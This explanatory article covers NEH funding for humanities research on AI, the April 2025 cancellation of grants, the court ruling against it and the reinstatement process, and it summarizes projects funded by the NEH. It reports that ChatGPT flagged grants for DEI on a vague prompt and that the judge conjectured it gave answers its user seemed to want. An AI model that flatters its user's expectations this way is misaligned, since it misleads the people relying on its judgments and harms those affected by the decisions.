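# Individual projects on artificial intelligence funded by the US National Endowment for the Humanities

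## How the NEH funds work on AI, and how its grants were cancelled and restored

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that pays for research, teaching and public programs in history, philosophy, literature, law, ethics and related fields. Congress created it in 1965. Its budget is about $200 million, small for a federal agency, according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*.

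Since 2023 the NEH has funded several dozen projects on the ethics, history and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Most are small, such as a scholar writing a book, a small team working on a study, or a university teaching instructors for a week. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, including nearly all the open grants from the Biden years, when the agency made its first AI awards. A federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026. The government has appealed, but the NEH has begun the slow process of reinstating grants.

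### From application to award

The NEH's founding law defines the humanities broadly enough to leave plenty of room for research on AI. The definition includes ethics, jurisprudence, philosophy and the parts of social science that use humanistic methods. In slides for applicants, however, NEH (2024) ruled out advocacy and policy work, scientific research, quantitative social science and the making of art. A philosopher can therefore get money to study what fairness means in automated decisions, but not to campaign for a particular AI law.

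An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant submits it through grants.gov, the federal government's grants website.
2. NEH staff sort the applications into panels.
3. A panel of expert reviewers evaluates each proposal.
4. NEH staff make their own recommendations on the basis of the reviews.
5. The National Council on the Humanities, which meets three times a year, reviews the applications and advises the chair. By law it consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints.
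6. The chair decides, and the NEH notifies the applicant.

In her May 2026 ruling on the cancellations, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon set out the law behind this procedure. The chair may not approve or reject an application before hearing from the Council, unless the Council fails to act within a reasonable time or has delegated decisions on requests of $30,000 or less. The Council's advice does not bind the chair, but chairs have followed it more than 90 percent of the time, according to testimony from Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for roughly two decades.

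In the fall of 2025 the White House fired most of the Council's members and kept four, all earlier Trump appointees, Reader Supported News reported.

### The kinds of award

Seven kinds of award have paid for most of the smaller AI projects.

| Award | Who may apply | What it pays for | Usual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Individual scholars, with or without a university post | Full-time research and writing | Up to $60,000 |
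| Public Scholars | Individual writers and scholars | A nonfiction book for general readers | Up to $60,000 |
| Summer Stipends | Individual scholars | A summer of research | A few thousand dollars |
| Dangers and Opportunities of Technology | Individuals and teams based at an institution | Research on technology and society | Up to $75,000 for one researcher, $150,000 for a team |
| Collaborative Research | Teams of two or more scholars | A joint publication, conference or website | Roughly $120,000 to $170,000 on average |
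| Institutes | Universities and other organizations that host them | A course of one to four weeks for schoolteachers or faculty | About $185,000 on average |
| Humanities Initiatives | Colleges and universities | New courses and programs | Low six figures |

The two limits for Dangers and Opportunities come from an NEH notice for 2023–24 that the listings site CultureSpot MC reposted. According to NEH's *Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* program page, grantees have up to 24 months and may produce anything from an article to a workshop. The averages are total funding divided by the number of awards. In August 2025, NEH awarded $2.5 million for 15 Collaborative Research grants and $2.4 million for 13 institutes for teachers and faculty. The Collaborative Research grants of July 2026 were smaller, averaging about $123,000.

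An award can combine outright funds, which the NEH pays whether or not the grantee raises other money, with matching funds, which it releases only as the grantee raises money elsewhere. Awards to individuals often limit other work. Several grantees told McMahon's court that they had to take leave from their jobs or give up teaching for the length of the grant, so a sum that is small by a university's standards may be most of a scholar's income for the year.

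### The AI initiative of October 2023

In October 2023 the NEH launched an agency-wide initiative called "Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence". It asked for research on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, especially its effects on truth, trust and democracy, on safety and security, and on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The agency presented this as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI. It also cited its founding law, in which Congress wanted Americans to be "masters of their technology and not its unthinking servants".

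Universities and research organizations could apply for up to $750,000 under a new program for AI research centers. Other applicants, including most of those in the table, used the NEH's general programs, which include a separate set of awards for faculty at historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges.

NEH (2024) announced that the initiative had awarded about $3.7 million by late August 2024. It is unclear which awards this total covers. The same announcement included $2.72 million for the first research centers. If the total counts them, about $1 million remains for everything else, which is less than the $1.9 million the NEH awarded to 19 Dangers and Opportunities projects in April 2024. In that case, the NEH cannot have counted all 19 as AI projects. Some plainly were not, such as a history of life-support technology in American hospitals and culture.

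The total also mixes research about AI with the building of AI tools. SubjectSpotter, a University of South Dakota project, is software that uses AI to add subject tags to digitized heritage materials so that people can search them more easily. Scholars want to study those collections, and AI is a tool for doing so. On the day it announced that grant, the NEH also announced a University of Kansas institute where participants study AI itself. The institute's subject is critical AI literacy, which means being able to use and judge AI systems and understanding their social effects. Anyone counting the NEH's work on AI has to separate the two kinds of project by hand.

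The grants for research centers are much larger. The first five went to the University of California, Davis ($499,717, on the democratization of AI), Bard College ($500,000, on Indigenous protocols for AI), North Carolina State University ($500,000, on the ethics of agent-based AI), the University of Oklahoma ($498,129, on creativity and authenticity) and the University of Richmond ($491,863 outright and $226,602 in matching funds, for a consortium of 16 liberal arts colleges). In August 2025 NEH funded five more centers for $3.2 million, including one at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University on trustworthy AI in health care. The ten grants total about $5.9 million, enough for almost a hundred Fellowships.

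### What changed after January 2025

The NEH's language on AI changed unevenly under President Trump. In September 2025 its *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* page still cited Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked on his first day in office, and still included a request for work on civil rights and civil liberties. The NEH had set up its research centers program for centers on the "ethical, legal, or societal implications" of AI. In *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence*, the call for a further round with a deadline of 1 October 2025, the aim became "a clearer understanding of AI and its implications for the United States". The statement of purpose no longer mentioned ethics, though an ethics center could still apply under it.

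A year later, the initiative was no longer in the menu on NEH's home page. The two initiatives still there were A More Perfect Union, which marks the country's 250th anniversary, and International Engagement.

Scholars of AI now have to rely on NEH's general programs, and not all of those are certain to continue. In July 2026 NEH was still funding new work through Collaborative Research, with seven awards, and Public Scholars, with five. The institutes last appeared in the August 2025 round. The Dangers and Opportunities program looks dormant. In the notice for its September 2024 deadline, *The National Endowment for the Humanities Dangers & Opportunities of Technology*, NEH staff expected to offer another deadline in the fall of 2025. The program is absent from the award lists of both August 2025 and July 2026, and the July 2026 list has no AI category.

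Much of the NEH's grant money has moved to American history. Nearly a third of the total announced in July 2026 went to projects celebrating the country's 250th anniversary, according to *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman 2026), an NPR report.

### The cancellations of April 2025

The cancellations stemmed from executive orders that Trump issued in the first weeks of his second term. Two orders of 20 January 2025 required agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for what the administration calls gender ideology. A third, in February, required them to review their grants with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new body in charge of cutting federal spending.

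NEH staff first reviewed grants dating from January 2021 onward and rated each one's connection to the forbidden subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. No grants were cancelled at this stage.

On 12 March 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. Neither had ever administered a grant or judged a humanities project. The agency's chair, Shelly Lowe, left that day at Trump's direction, according to the timeline in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. Its general counsel, Michael McDonald, became acting chair. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

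Fox then used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI in grants that the NEH's staff had not connected with it. His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required an answer that started with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs in the later lawsuits, found from his spreadsheet that he had submitted 1,162 grant descriptions. He and Cavanaugh worked from the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, the size of each grant and the money left in it, and did not read the applications or the reviewers' reports.

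Some of ChatGPT's answers were bizarre. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for the recovery of ancient writings attributed to Moses, because these bear on Jewish thought. McMahon conjectured that the software might have been giving the answers its user seemed to want. But the breadth of the question may be enough to explain the results, since much humanities research relates "at all" to some group of people.

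McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component in their stated rationale should keep their money, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice.

The notices went out between 1 and 3 April. Fox sent them from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE staff had added. They did not mention DEI. One version gave the reason that the NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and cited an order against activities that no statute requires. It also claimed that the grantee had failed to comply with the grant's terms, without naming any failure.

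DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. A grant awarded before January 2025 and still open was therefore very likely to be cancelled, whether or not it funded a project on AI.

Scholars with individual awards had few ways to replace the lost money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had taken leave from teaching to work on a book about mind and consciousness, supported by a $60,000 Fellowship. Her grant ended three months into the year, with part of the money unpaid. Elizabeth Kadetsky of Pennsylvania State University lost a $60,000 Public Scholars award four weeks before it was due to start.

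### The lawsuits and the ruling of May 2026

The American Historical Association, the Modern Language Association and the American Council of Learned Societies sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and seven individual grantees filed a second suit on 12 May. Judge McMahon of the Southern District of New York combined the two cases.

On 25 July 2025 she issued an injunction that suspended the cancellations and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else while the case went on. She did not order the agency to pay the grantees, because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims could do that, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a running history of the case.

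The evidence about ChatGPT came out only after a dispute over documents. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered a proper search in December 2025, and the government then produced about 3,700 more.

Her ruling of 7 May 2026 went against the government on three grounds:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because officials singled out grants for their viewpoint on DEI and their association with the Biden administration.
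- They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment. Officials had sorted grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits, with no rational link to a legitimate government interest.
- They were *ultra vires*, that is, beyond the legal powers of those who acted. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the chair, and no statute gave any to DOGE.

The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce discretionary spending, and maintained that McDonald had made the final decision. The first argument has some merit, since new administrations do bring new priorities, and McMahon had already dismissed the claims about closed programs and future funding. But these grants had already been awarded. The law provides remedies when a particular grantee fails to do the work, and Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations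 in his two decades at the agency. McDonald's own email cast doubt on the claim that he had made the final decision. Wolfson, by then the acting chairman and himself a defendant, conceded that the email was "hard to reconcile" with the government's account.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and permanently barred it from enforcing them or spending the money elsewhere. The order covers every grant in the mass termination, including those of scholars who never sued (Authors Guild, 2026). Another federal court had ordered the government to return the funds of University of California campuses, but at least 19 other campuses in the state did not get theirs back, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California colleges lost millions in humanities purge. Their projects might not recover*.

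### Reinstatement, appeal and payment

To have a grant reinstated, a grantee must first submit a form confirming that the project can still go ahead, according to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June. The agency may ask for more information. It then issues a revised notice of action, which the grantee needs before drawing funds. The NEH can refuse if the project has changed so much that it is no longer recognisable or if the institution no longer has qualified people to run it.

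Grantees had until 30 November 2026 to submit the form without asking for an extension. That date has passed, and the agency may now close the awards of grantees who never replied, using 4 April 2025 as the end date for their projects.

Reinstated projects get new end dates. Each receives three months to restart, plus an extension that depends on how much time was left in April 2025:

- four further months, if 120 days or fewer remained;
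- twelve further months, if between 121 and 365 days remained;
- for longer grants, an extension as long as the interruption itself.

A Fellowship for calendar year 2025 is in the middle group. If the NEH reinstated it at the end of August 2026, the scholar would have until the end of November 2027.

Reinstatement does not increase the total amount of a grant, even to compensate for the delay. Grantees who continued or finished their projects without support during the interruption can claim eligible costs from that period. An award with no federal funds left can be formally reinstated, but the grantee receives no more money.

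The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5 percent of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers win a fee from it. The lawyers had asked for 15 percent. For a Fellowship with the full $60,000 unpaid, the amount held back is $1,500. On 7 August the NEH announced that the Senate had confirmed McDonald as chairman.

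The NEH did not withdraw its offer to reinstate grants when the government appealed, and its home page still linked to the instructions in September. The agency warned in June that processing could take several months, and its reinstatement page does not show how many awards have been restored or how much money has been paid. In late June, Andersen (2026), in *NEH Reinstatements*, asked on a forum for university grant administrators whether anyone had yet had an award reinstated. The one colleague who replied had submitted her form the same day and was waiting.

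## Books and studies by single scholars

In April 2024 the NEH made 12 awards to individual scholars through its Dangers and Opportunities program, five of them for work on AI or on the data and computing behind it. At least three scholars of AI received Summer Stipends that month. An earlier round, listed in NEH's *August 2023 Awards for Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2023), included three projects on related subjects. The award amounts for April 2024 come from NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, April 2024* (2024).

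| Scholar | Institution | Award | Sum | Planned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Asaro | New School | Dangers and Opportunities, 2024 | $74,991 | Book |
| Kathleen Vogel | Arizona State University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2024 | $74,928 | Book and articles |
| Charlotte Kent | Montclair State University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2024 | $74,999 | Articles and a book manuscript |
| James Garrison | Baldwin Wallace University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2024 | $74,850 | Research toward a book |
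| Adam Diller | University of Wisconsin, Oshkosh | Dangers and Opportunities, 2024 | Up to $75,000 | Book and public events |
| Mihaela Mihailova | San Francisco State University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2023 | $74,879 | Research on deepfakes |
| Johannes Himmelreich | Syracuse University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2023 | $73,670 | Co-authored book |
| Kirsten Ostherr | Rice University | Dangers and Opportunities, 2023 | About $75,000 | Book |
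| Lindsay Brainard | University of Alabama at Birmingham | Summer Stipend, 2024 | $6,000 | Article |
| Nell Haynes | Saint Mary's College, Indiana | Summer Stipend, 2024 | $6,000 | Ethnographic research |
| Annette Vee | University of Pittsburgh | Summer Stipend, 2024 | $6,000 | Two essays |

Ten of the 12 individual awards of April 2024 were between $74,347 and $75,000, the program's limit for one researcher, and Diller's was probably in the same range. Together the five projects cost at most $375,000, less than any of the first five AI research centers.

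DOGE very probably cancelled all five grants, since it spared few open grants from the Biden years. The NEH announced the five on 16 April 2024, so even a twelve-month grant that began that day would still have been open when the cancellation notices went out in the first days of April 2025. The NEH's award lists show what the agency offered, but not which awards DOGE cancelled or what the grantees published.

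After Judge McMahon's ruling, the universities that formally hold these awards could ask the NEH to reinstate any that DOGE had cancelled. The extension for the interruption could delay a manuscript due in the autumn of 2026 until 2028.

### Manipulation and personal data

Peter Asaro trained in philosophy and computer science and is best known for campaigning against autonomous weapons. He is vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organizations that wants a United Nations treaty on these weapons. He developed his NEH proposal during a sabbatical at the University of Washington, which has a leading center for research on disinformation. In 2024 he discussed the project with Emma Minor in *Choice in the Age of AI*, an interview for the New School's School of Media Studies. He had just received two years of funding and planned to teach a seminar on the subject the following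 semester.

His argument starts from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a book on how companies profit from personal data. Advertisers, who once addressed broad groups, now tailor messages to each person using records of that person's behavior, and AI makes the messages more persuasive and better at holding attention. Political campaigns can do the same.

Asaro was more worried about the next generation or two of AI. A system with a detailed picture of someone's psychology could threaten whatever that person values most. It could also pose as a friend or relative, using private information to seem genuine. He told Minor that criminals had already used such information to write fake ransom notes. He wants regulation now, including privacy rules that keep personal data out of AI models of individual psychology.

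How much privacy rules would help depends on where the manipulator's information comes from. They would hamper a system built on purchased browsing records, but would do much less about one that learns what it needs during the conversation or from what the victim's family has posted in public. Asaro did not discuss this in the interview, but a book on regulation would have to cover it.

The NEH described the project as research on the potential for manipulation and deception, and did not mention regulation. Asaro described it as a book about AI disinformation and "how we might regulate it". The agency's rule against advocacy and policy work probably allows a book on how the law should treat manipulation, since jurisprudence counts as one of the humanities.

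Asaro also objects to personalization that deceives nobody. When everyone gets different search results, music and news, people lose the shared stories that art and mass media once gave them, and he believes that divisive politics and extremism follow. He wants filmmakers, writers and other media producers to work with communities so that algorithms serve the group's interests. This part of the argument is harder to support, because propagandists have used mass media too, and Asaro concedes that it brought people together imperfectly.

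Asaro's work on weapons suggests why he cares so much about personal data. A weapon designed to target people has to build a digital representation of them. He considers any such representation reductive, and he considers a weapon that relies on one dehumanizing. A manipulative system also relies on a representation, in this case of a person's mind, and it becomes more dangerous as the representation becomes more accurate.

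James Garrison proposed a book, *The Subject Project*, on how consciousness and behavior change as people become more aware of being a source of data. An employee who knows that the company stores every message may write differently even if nobody reads them. This can happen without anyone manipulating the employee, so privacy rules would help only if people knew about and trusted them. The book's subtitle, *Human Visibility, Vulnerability, and Diversity in the Data Age*, would have stood out in a search for DEI projects, though by April 2025 the subject of a grant made little difference.

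Johannes Himmelreich's *Good Decisions*, from the 2023 round, is a proposed book on the ethics of data science and the people who work with data. He treats data science as a moral practice. The NEH listed the project as an individual award even though he planned to write the book with a co-author.

### AI in intelligence work

Kathleen Vogel proposed a book and related articles on the social implications of AI in the US national security community. The NEH's one-sentence description, which also appears in *Announcing New ODH Awards (April 2024)* (2024), does not give her method.

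Intelligence agencies classify much of what they do, so a scholar who wants to publish depends on open documents and on what current and former officials are willing to discuss. Outsiders can study the social questions more easily than the systems themselves. For example, if an analyst relies on a machine's summary of thousands of messages, someone still has to decide how far to trust the summary and who is responsible for a mistaken judgment.

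Jordan Branch of Claremont McKenna College received $74,648 in the same round for a book on information technology, war and state sovereignty. The book covers war planning, drones and digital mapping, so it is close to Vogel's subject, but the NEH did not mention AI when it described the book.

### Art and writing made with AI

Charlotte Kent's project, *Arts, Agency, and Automation*, is about agency, the capacity to act and to be responsible for the result, in art made with generative AI. Someone who makes a picture with an image generator writes a prompt, chooses among the results and perhaps edits one. The model supplies much of the visible form, using patterns it learned from other people's pictures, so it is hard to say who made the picture, and in what sense.

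Kent planned to combine research from several disciplines with interviews of internationally recognized artists. These artists can explain in detail which decisions they made and which they left to the machine, but they are less useful sources on illustrators who lose commissions to the same tools. A team at the University of Pennsylvania studied the effects on creative workers in the same funding round.

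Drawing on John Dewey's *Art as Experience*, Asaro told Minor that AI can copy the artistic patterns of the past but lacks the emotional life and reflection behind real expression. In its current form, he said, it is "doomed to imitation". But an artist who uses AI does have an emotional life, so Dewey's argument may show that AI is not an artist on its own while leaving open whether a person can make art with it. Kent's interviews are relevant to that question.

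Mihaela Mihailova's project on deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or recordings of people) also treats AI as an artistic medium. The public knows deepfakes mainly as a means of deception. Mihailova proposed to study their use in digital art, social activism, museum exhibits, film and television. She planned to examine their aesthetics, how they spread and what kind of thing a deepfake is.

The Summer Stipends paid for shorter work on similar questions. According to NEH, they support two months of full-time research, and 97 scholars received them in April 2024. Nell Haynes proposed ethnographic research on how image generators may change the meaning and value of art. Lindsay Brainard planned an article on the value of human creativity as the use of AI increases. Brainard's question is partly about what people should value, so Haynes's findings about what they do value could not fully answer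 it.

Annette Vee proposed two essays for general readers on the history of automated writing, from the androids of the 18th century (machines that imitated human activities) to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Joshua Lam of Michigan State University received the same sum to finish a book on the human automaton in American literature and culture between 1880 and 1950, and how it became a racial stereotype.

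A scholar who used a stipend in the summer of 2024 had finished the funded work months before the cancellations. The larger awards paid for much more research, but they lasted longer, so DOGE could cancel them before the work was finished.

### Google in The Dalles and the history of computing

Adam Diller studies the data center that Google began in 2006 in The Dalles, Oregon. It was the first that the company owned and operated, according to *Join our team*, Google's recruitment page for the site. Google says it has invested more than $2.4 billion in the state. The Dalles has about 16,000 people and lies on the dry side of Oregon, 85 miles east of Portland.

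The title *Project 02* comes from the secrecy around Google's arrival. When the company's representatives first looked for a site, they did not say who they worked for. They and city officials called the plan "Project O2" when it began in 2005, according to Willamette Week's *Welcome to Googleville*, though one person the paper interviewed called it "the worst-kept secret in town". Even after the data center opened, few people knew how many servers it held.

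Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* (2023) described a town that had gained tax revenue and jobs but was fighting over the data center's use of water. Residents were still uneasy about how much the company kept from them. This secrecy is part of the story for a historian, but it also makes the research harder. Without free access to Google's records, Diller would have to rely heavily on public documents, the local press and the people who live there.

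Diller had studied the data center for years before the NEH award. In his doctoral dissertation at Temple University, *Project 02* (Diller, 2021), he examined it through media, power and ecology. He argued that the climate emergency and the crises that come with it span such large scales of space and time that simple accounts of cause and effect fail, and that the humanities therefore need new ways of doing research. A data center is a good example because someone who searches the web in another state may be using water and electricity in a dry part of Oregon without knowing it.

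The NEH award was for a scholarly book and public events on the history of the center. The new subtitle, *Twenty Years of Google in The Dalles, Oregon*, suggests a more chronological account than the dissertation. The twenty years, counted from 2006, end in 2026, when a two-year grant from 2024 would normally have finished.

Neither Diller's title nor the NEH's description mentions AI, and Google built the data center long before the current chatbots. But companies train and run AI models in data centers like it, and towns negotiating over new ones face many of the questions The Dalles has faced since 2005.

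Two other scholars with NEH awards have worked on the longer history of computing and data. Kirsten Ostherr proposed a book on computational approaches to health care from the 1960s to the 2000s. Brian Michael Murphy, a Summer Stipend recipient, published *We the Dead: Preserving Data at the End of the World* with the University of North Carolina Press in 2022. NEH's *We the Dead* (2024) includes an interview about the book. Murphy traces what he calls the data complex to the early 20th century, well before the digital computer. He argues that the wish to preserve records has since permanently entangled people with data, including data about their finances and love lives.

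### Individual awards since the cancellations

The NEH's award lists for May 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 include no award to an individual for work on AI.

NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, May 2025* (2025) included five Public Scholars awards of $60,000 each and 18 Summer Stipends, which had risen to $8,000 each. Of these, the closest to computing was a stipend for Elizabeth Thill of Indiana University to write and code an online database of 3D models of the third-century Great Marble Map of Rome. The list's only Dangers and Opportunities award went to a team at Georgetown University.

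NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, January 2026* (2026) lists 25 Fellowships, none of them on AI. Their subjects included German idealism, Plato on the soul and infectious disease during the American Revolution. The AI projects in that round were for teaching, and the money went to universities. NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, July 2026* (2026) lists five Public Scholars, two working on George Washington and the others on Walt Whitman, *Moby-Dick* and a 19th-century Iranian American political activist.

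These lists leave out unsuccessful applicants, so they do not prove that the NEH has turned against scholars of AI. The numbers are also small. About one in 32 Summer Stipends went to work on AI in April 2024, and at that rate a round of 18 would more likely than not include none on AI. The apparent end of the Dangers and Opportunities program matters more. In a single round, it funded five individual projects on AI, data and computing, each with an award worth more than twelve times a 2024 stipend.

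## Team research and public programs

The Dangers and Opportunities program also funded teams. Five of its seven team awards of April 2024, worth $731,338 together, supported work on AI or algorithms. One was for a study of new teachers and ChatGPT. The other four went to Bucknell University, the University of Connecticut, the University of Pennsylvania and New York University.

NEH announced them on the same day as the individual awards, so DOGE very probably cancelled all five of these too.

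### Algorithms in Pennsylvania's prisons

At Bucknell University, the geographer Vanessa Massaro, the computer scientist Darakhshan Mir and the mathematician Nathan Ryan received $149,251 to study how algorithmic decision tools affect the lives of incarcerated people. They had already obtained parole-related records from the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections, which they requested in 2018. The records contain more than 1,200 variables on over 280,000 people, including mental health diagnoses and disciplinary actions. According to the university, an earlier $60,000 award from Google paid for a year of comparing the records with interviews with incarcerated people.

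Much of the team's published work is about the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool, or PACT, which the department introduced in 1991 to decide how closely staff should guard each prisoner. PACT is a scoring formula, far simpler than a chatbot. The process has three steps:

1. When a prisoner arrives, staff use PACT to calculate a custody level from 1 (community corrections) to 5 (maximum security).
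2. Staff can override the result, either at their discretion or because a law or policy requires it.
3. Every year they repeat the process with a variant of the formula, and can override that result too.

The department keeps the formula confidential. From its documents and data, the team worked out that the severity of the offense and the person's criminal history go into the score. They also examined other variables, including escapes, disciplinary reports, age, marital status and whether the person had a job when committed to prison. The resulting level affects much of a prisoner's daily life, including visits, and prisoners with visitors are more likely to get parole.

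Bias can enter PACT even if its formula doesn't include a prisoner's race, although supporters have long claimed that PACT reduces bias because it relies on behavior. Disciplinary reports weigh heavily in the yearly review, and the researchers saw reason to believe that the reporting process is biased against Black prisoners. People at higher custody levels also tend to have more conduct violations, which can keep them at those levels. Having a job depends partly on how many jobs are near home. The word "escape" can also mislead, since Pennsylvania law applies it even to someone who fails to return from temporary leave.

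To measure the disparities, the researchers built statistical models that imitate the department's decisions, as they explain in *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021). They used logistic regression, which estimates a probability *p* from the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of high custody (level 4 or 5), each *x* is a fact about the prisoner, and each *b* is the weight of that fact. Adding one to *x*₁ multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *e* to the power *b*₁. For example, each extra point on the "institutional adjustment" score multiplied the odds by 2.09. One point would raise a 20 percent chance to about 34 percent.

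The team analyzed people incarcerated in 2017. The most influential variables in the model of first classifications included whether the department had recorded the person as female, Black or Hispanic. Black prisoners and young prisoners were much more likely than others to start in high custody, while women and older people were less likely. At the yearly review, each additional disciplinary report multiplied the odds of high custody by about 3.5. The models of overrides were less accurate, so the team learned less about the staff's part in the disparities.

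The severity of the offense and the person's prior record seemed to matter little, which is surprising for a security tool. The data may partly explain this. The department had not supplied official scores for either, so the researchers estimated them from the criminal code and used the highest value when a record was vague. Rough estimates can make the offense appear to have less influence on the outcome than it did, and some of its effect may then appear to be an effect of race. The results are good evidence that outcomes are unequal but weaker evidence of what in the process causes this.

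A companion paper, *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021), covers PACT's history and concludes that its design puts control ahead of rehabilitation. It also reports racial bias, as well as errors and omissions in the records. For *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms* (2021), Dhar and three co-authors simulated custody assignments to study how uncertainty spreads through them. All three papers date from December 2021, more than two years before the NEH award, so they are groundwork for the project rather than its results.

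### From the formula to the institution

In the month of the award, the Bucknell team published an essay with Terrell Mosley, who has been in prison himself and helps people in central Pennsylvania after their release. In *Counterdata*, Massaro, Mir and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should use prison data to judge institutions instead of individuals.

One of their examples is "Jessi", a composite of three of Mosley's clients. He started using drugs young and completed a program for first-time offenders, but then failed a drug test on probation and went to jail. At 20, he had been under supervision ever since his first charge. The department's data record this as a violation by Jessi. The authors ask whether it was instead a failure by his probation officer or the program.

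They would likewise treat the recidivism rate, the share of people who return to prison within one or three years, as a measure of how well the prisons work. They also want data that the state does not collect, such as how fair parolees think their officers are and what halfway houses do with residents' money. In her fieldwork in Philadelphia, Massaro often heard that residents' paychecks had gone missing.

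The proposal is useful, but blaming an institution takes as much care as blaming a person. If one officer sends twice as many parolees back to prison as another, the first may be harsher or may have more difficult cases. A researcher could tell which only by comparing officers with similar parolees.

Massaro and colleagues also criticize "desistance", a newer measure of how far someone has moved away from crime, arguing that it, too, puts the responsibility on the individual. The department found that nine out of ten people leaving its prisons were offending less often, less seriously or not at all, yet about half still return to prison. Both figures can be correct because someone who returns for a lesser offense still counts as improving.

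For the NEH project, *(Re)locating Trauma*, the team planned to use stories of incarceration to map the dangers of these algorithms. Stories can show how a custody level affected someone's family or health, which is hard to learn from 1,200 variables. They also help explain why this is a humanities project, since the NEH does not fund quantitative social science.

Another group, the Prison Data Collective, studies STRONG-R, a proprietary risk assessment that also affects prisoners' security classification in the state, according to *Dasha Pruss*, the Berkman Klein Center's profile of one of the group's members. A company that owns a formula may have commercial reasons to keep it secret, in addition to the department's security concerns.

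### Slavery in stories about AI

At the University of Connecticut, Anna Mae Duane, a literary scholar, and Stephen Dyson, a political scientist, received $137,974 for a podcast series and scholarly book chapters on how stories of slavery and servitude have influenced the way people understand AI and think about its ethics.

The connection is much older than the computer. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if tools could do their work on command. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and derives from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labor. In the play, a company sells artificial workers who eventually revolt and kill nearly everyone.

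Stories like these offer two familiar characters: the perfect servant, as in an advertisement for a tireless digital assistant, and the rebel, as in a film about a machine uprising. Both reflect an owner's hopes or fears. Frederick Douglass and others who escaped from slavery wrote about it differently, as people whom the law treated as property. Someone who knows only the owners' stories may ask whether AI will obey but never whether it could have interests of its own.

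Finding resemblances between old stories and new ideas is easier than proving that the stories influenced the ideas. People may fear a disobedient machine because of a film, but they may also have heard good technical reasons to worry. To make a strong case, Duane and Dyson would have to trace particular plots or phrases from one period to the next, or show that the stories change how people reason.

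Comparing AI systems to slaves may also make slavery seem less terrible than it was, because enslaved people were human beings who obviously suffered, and nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer. But slaveholders had a strong motive to deny that the people they enslaved mattered, and the owners of a profitable AI system would have a similar one.

The podcast is the clearest example of a public program on AI among the NEH's smaller awards, though a research program funded it. In the same round, the NEH's media program awarded $350,000 for seven 40-minute podcast episodes on Uyghur culture. Duane and Dyson's award was about 40 percent of that amount and covered both the podcast and the book chapters. Losing the grant midway would probably hurt the podcast more than the chapters, because recording and editing usually cost money, while professors can write chapters without a grant.

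### Unions and creative work

Julia Ticona of the University of Pennsylvania and Caitlin Petre of Rutgers University received $149,971 for *Imagining AI in Organized Labor*. They planned journal articles on how people in creative industries engage with generative AI and how it may affect arts and culture. The workers in their project may have to negotiate with an employer over AI, whereas the artists in Charlotte Kent's study can often decide for themselves whether to use it.

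The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike shows what such workers can bargain about. The Writers Guild of America won a contract under which AI-generated text does not count as literary material. Without this rule, a studio could generate a rough script, hire a writer to fix it and pay only the lower rate for a rewrite. The writer might do most of the creative work but lose money and credit. The dispute was partly about what a writer contributes, which fits the project's subtitle, *Struggles over the Value of Cultural Work*.

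The word "imagining" in the title matters because unions have to negotiate before they know what AI will be able to do. A union that expects AI to replace its members may try to ban it, while one that expects AI to be a useful tool may ask for training and a share of the savings. Either expectation can be wrong, and the writers' contract ran for three years, a long time in the development of generative AI.

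Many illustrators and translators are freelancers with no union contract, so a client can replace them with software without negotiating. A study of unions can show how resistance works where workers have some power, but it may make resistance look more effective than it is for most people in the arts.

### Human connection in health care

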